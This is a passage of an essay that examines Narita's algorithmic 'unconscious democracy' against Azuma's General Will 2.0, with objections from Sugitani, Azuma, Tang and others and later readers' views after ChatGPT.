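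Part of the appeal is that public debate demands a lot of people. In *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility*, Teraoka (2017) points out that the ideal of deliberative democracy assumes every participant is familiar with the topic, which becomes less realistic as society grows more complicated. Even people who have never studied a question leave traces of what they want.

Sugitani calls the two schemes extremely similar, and they do draw on the same kind of data. But Azuma's needs politicians who can use the data, which a cat could not do. The Japan Times' *Visualizing Japan's ugly online desires* (2015), which draws on an interview with Azuma, explains that politicians would see the public's desires without having to obey them. The data could help to focus a debate, or to restrain an out-of-control debate among experts and parties. In *Can democracy "really" be updated?*, nishio (2024)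 reports that the engineer Daisuke Katsura remembers the book's central image as a screen in parliament showing the general will.

Azuma's optimism had largely gone by 2015. He told The Japan Times that after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident, the governing Liberal Democratic Party had used the internet to foster populism instead of the new way of making decisions he had hoped for. Ultra-nationalists had also become more conspicuous online. Azuma still thought it useful to make such feelings visible, because people have to recognise their own ugliness before they can act differently.

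This is a serious difficulty for Narita. In Azuma's scheme, a politician who sees hatred of a neighbouring country on the screen can decline to act on it. An algorithm that turns preferences into policy would ignore some of them only if somebody wrote an instruction to do so. Narita does have people reject the algorithm's bad choices, but they would include the people whose hatred was in the data.

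### Sugitani's objections

Azuma later raised a different doubt in a three-way discussion published in 2019, which Sugitani quotes. Azuma said that a general will produced in real time becomes unstable, so the nation's opinion changes from one day to the next. Sugitani finds no firm reason for this unease in the discussion, but he builds his own objection from it. He argues that a government that could watch opinion change daily might be unable to decide anything, and he questions whether it is good to measure and satisfy preferences instantly at all.

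Narita has two good replies. The weight people give to broad aims such as health and jobs probably changes more slowly than their opinion of a particular bill. The algorithm could also average its readings over time. Suppose support for an aim jumps from 40 to 60 per cent and stays there. A system that averages the last hundred days would reach 50 per cent on the fiftieth day, while a jump that lasted only a week would move the average by less than 2 points. Fifty days is still much quicker than waiting years for an election. Sugitani himself accepts that choosing carefully how visible to make public opinion might avoid the problem.

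But averaging would not remove a tension in Narita's own work. He and Sudo hoped for governments that could take unpopular but effective action. A system that closely follows people's preferences could do this only if it distinguished their dislike of a measure from their support for its aim, and behavioural data do not always show the difference. For example, someone who avoids a vaccination clinic may fear needles but still want the epidemic to end.

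Sugitani also doubts that evidence can settle questions of value. His example is Article 9 of the constitution, in which Japan renounces war. Whether to revise it depends partly on how one reads the international situation, but also on what kind of country Japan should be and how one views World War II. An algorithm could count people's preferences instead, but the two sides are often nearly level in polls, and a foreign crisis could swing the result. Sugitani asks whether a country could realistically rewrite its constitution each time the majority changed.

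Narita could answer that goal discovery, like a referendum, only finds out what people value, not whether they are right. That is good enough for many decisions. Even Ohya, who rejects "Database Politics" as a general approach, accepts that simulations using car navigation data could be a better guide than elected politicians to whether a city needs a new bridge.

Article 9 is harder because opinion is evenly divided and the choice is so important. The algorithm could require a large majority before changing the constitution, but somebody would have to decide that Article 9 needs a larger majority than building a bridge does. Sugitani concludes that some policies can suitably be decided by evidence but others cannot, however good the algorithm is. If he is right, Narita's proposal might work for the head of a roads department but not for a prime minister.

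Sugitani's most general objection concerns nihilism, which he defines, following Friedrich Nietzsche, as the condition of a society that has lost its absolute values. People in that condition stop asking what a good life is and live to satisfy their desires. Sugitani thinks only such a society would idealize a system that detects and satisfies preferences as quickly as possible. Narita had dismissed one reform of elections after another because none was a fundamental solution, and Sugitani makes the same complaint about Narita's proposal. Democracy has no standard of its own for judging whether a popular wish is good or bad, and if that is the underlying problem, replacing elections won't solve it and may make it worse.

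The best reply is that elections don't give people a purpose in life either. Someone who no longer had to study city budgets would have more time for religion, family or philosophy, and Sugitani himself suggests that education may be part of the remedy. He also warns that people who cannot bear a lack of meaning may turn to fanatical ideas and extreme religions, but he gives no evidence that satisfying preferences more efficiently would make this more common.

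The objection is more convincing without the sweeping claim about nihilism. During an election campaign, people hear others tell them that what they want is wrong, and a few change their minds. A system that infers preferences from behaviour doesn't need people to argue about what they want, but the online hatred that worried Azuma is a reason for them to keep doing so.

### Politicians who have to take a position

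Azuma has since moved further from the hope that technology could improve democracy. In September 2024 he held a seven-and-a-half-hour public discussion with Katsura and Anno. Anno said that *General Will 2.0* had influenced his campaign for governor of Tokyo. Afterwards he singled out a question about why Azuma's argument had changed between that book and a later one, *The Philosophy of Correctability*.

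After the event, Azuma argued in posts collected by nishio in *technology makes ambiguity of democracy visualization* that "democracy" and "deliberation" are vague by nature, and that research can't make them precise enough to give engineers a goal. Azuma concluded that technology can make this vagueness visible but cannot improve democracy. This goes a little too far, because a tool can improve something specific, such as how many people read a proposal, without a definition of democracy. But it is a strong objection to Narita's claim that democracy is the transformation of data, since a designer has to know what makes a transformation good.

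Azuma uses "correctability" to mean, roughly, a society's ability to revise itself when people object. At a public event in March 2026, recorded in *A dialogue with Hiroki Azuma* (Tang and Azuma, 2026), he illustrated it with the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who insists that two plus two equals five because everybody else is so sure that reason will improve the world. Azuma said that politics must have room for such people, and that trying to optimise everything tends to make people unhappy. Narita's system would record what such a man buys and where he goes, but it could easily miss his objection to the system itself.

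Audrey Tang gave a more practical example at the same event. In 2020 Taiwan's government distributed face masks by a method it thought fair because everyone was the same distance from a supply. The opposition examined the open data and found that ten kilometres could mean a ten-minute metro ride in the city but a three-hour wait for a bus in the countryside. It designed another method and raised the matter in parliament, and the government adopted the change within three days. An algorithm could have used travel time from the beginning, but somebody first had to notice that distance was the wrong measure, and here it was politicians with a reason to look for the government's mistakes. If every party put up cats, a different institution would have to look for those mistakes.

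Azuma also observed that people now distort how they express themselves so that AI can process it more easily. People could distort behavioural data in the same way. Once they knew that their shopping affected the health budget, some would shop with the budget in mind, and their data would no longer show what they wanted when they weren't thinking about politics.

The pseudonymous writer blu3mo, who had been watching one of Azuma's livestreams, wrote a note contrasting Narita's politicians with Anno. In Narita's model politicians are like cats and don't need to make decisions, whereas in Anno's they are expected to. blu3mo complained that nobody could tell how Anno would decide. In his rough budget, Anno's plans took up 1 per cent of annual spending, but he set no clear priorities for the other 99 per cent. Voters did not know, for instance, whether he would put medical care for the elderly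 before support for families with children.

No politician can announce a position on every such choice in advance. blu3mo suggests that voters therefore use clues such as personality, party and personal history to build a mental model of how a candidate decides. For example, they may expect someone who grew up poor to spend more on fighting poverty. Anno presented himself as colourless, and blu3mo could think of few such clues about him beyond his not having cut his hair to win votes.

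blu3mo's remedy was to have Anno answer a million specific dilemmas, train a model on his answers and let voters question it through his avatar. That would be close to the opposite of a mascot, since the virtual figure would show voters how a real politician thinks. blu3mo also saw the drawback, which is that people may not vote for a candidate who tells them plainly that they will lose out.

Azuma described a similar problem at the 2026 event. When Anno, by then the leader of a party in parliament, was asked about the American attack on Iran, he answered that there was not yet enough information and that people should start thinking about it together. Critics attacked this answer. Azuma, a friend of his, thought it was honest but said that voters may want something else from a politician, who has to take a position even when information is incomplete. One friend's explanation of one episode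 doesn't show how voters in general would react. But if Azuma is right, a mascot that never took a position would disappoint people even if an algorithm were governing well.

### Readers after ChatGPT

Some readers thought the book had come out too early. The software engineer Hirokazu Nishio, who publishes his notes as nishio, saved a July 2023 comment from a shared chat page. The commenter had been hearing about broad listening and now found Narita's book very relevant. It had come out a few months before ChatGPT, which the commenter thought was why people had called its ideas irresponsible or delusional. In the commenter's view, unconscious democracy is broad listening with every step automated.

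Language models remove one practical obstacle, because software can now sort through what very many people write in their own words. But broad listening mostly gathers what people choose to say, while Narita also wants data that they produce without meaning to. Katsura thought that the screen in *General Will 2.0* was a form of broad listening. The same tool therefore suits both *General Will 2.0*, in which politicians keep their jobs, and Narita's book, in which cats could replace them, so its arrival gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

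Touki Yuki, the critic who feared rule by technocrats, replied to Narita by proposing a smaller and earlier change in an essay on democracy in the "21.5th century". Touki Yuki would keep voting but replace what nishio's notes call "prehistoric" methods with new voting systems. For example, a ballot that let people show how strongly they felt would answer some of Narita's complaint that a vote carries too little information, and voters could still dismiss the people in charge. The notes add that democracy makes revolutions less bloody, another advantage that Narita's growth figures could not capture.

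In April 2025, *Narita-type digital democracy and Audrey-type digital democracy* (nishio, 2025) placed Narita's and Tang's models at opposite ends of a spectrum. Tang shares Narita's impatience with elections but wants citizens to take part deliberately. Nishio thinks society will fall towards Narita's end if people leave things alone. He wrote that working towards Tang's end can postpone this, though society can never fully reach that end, and that he did not know whether the effort was right. He was also unsure where to place futarchy, a proposal to let betting markets choose policies.

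These are brief remarks, and Nishio gives no evidence for the prediction. One reason to take it seriously is that participation takes effort every time, whereas phones and shops collect data without people having to do anything. The decline of Taiwan's Join platform fits this, but the thousands of suggestions sent to Anno's party show that people will still make the effort when they expect somebody to read them. The gradual shift Nishio predicts would also stop well short of putting a cat in office, since ministers could rely on behavioural data a little more each year and still decide for themselves what to do with it.
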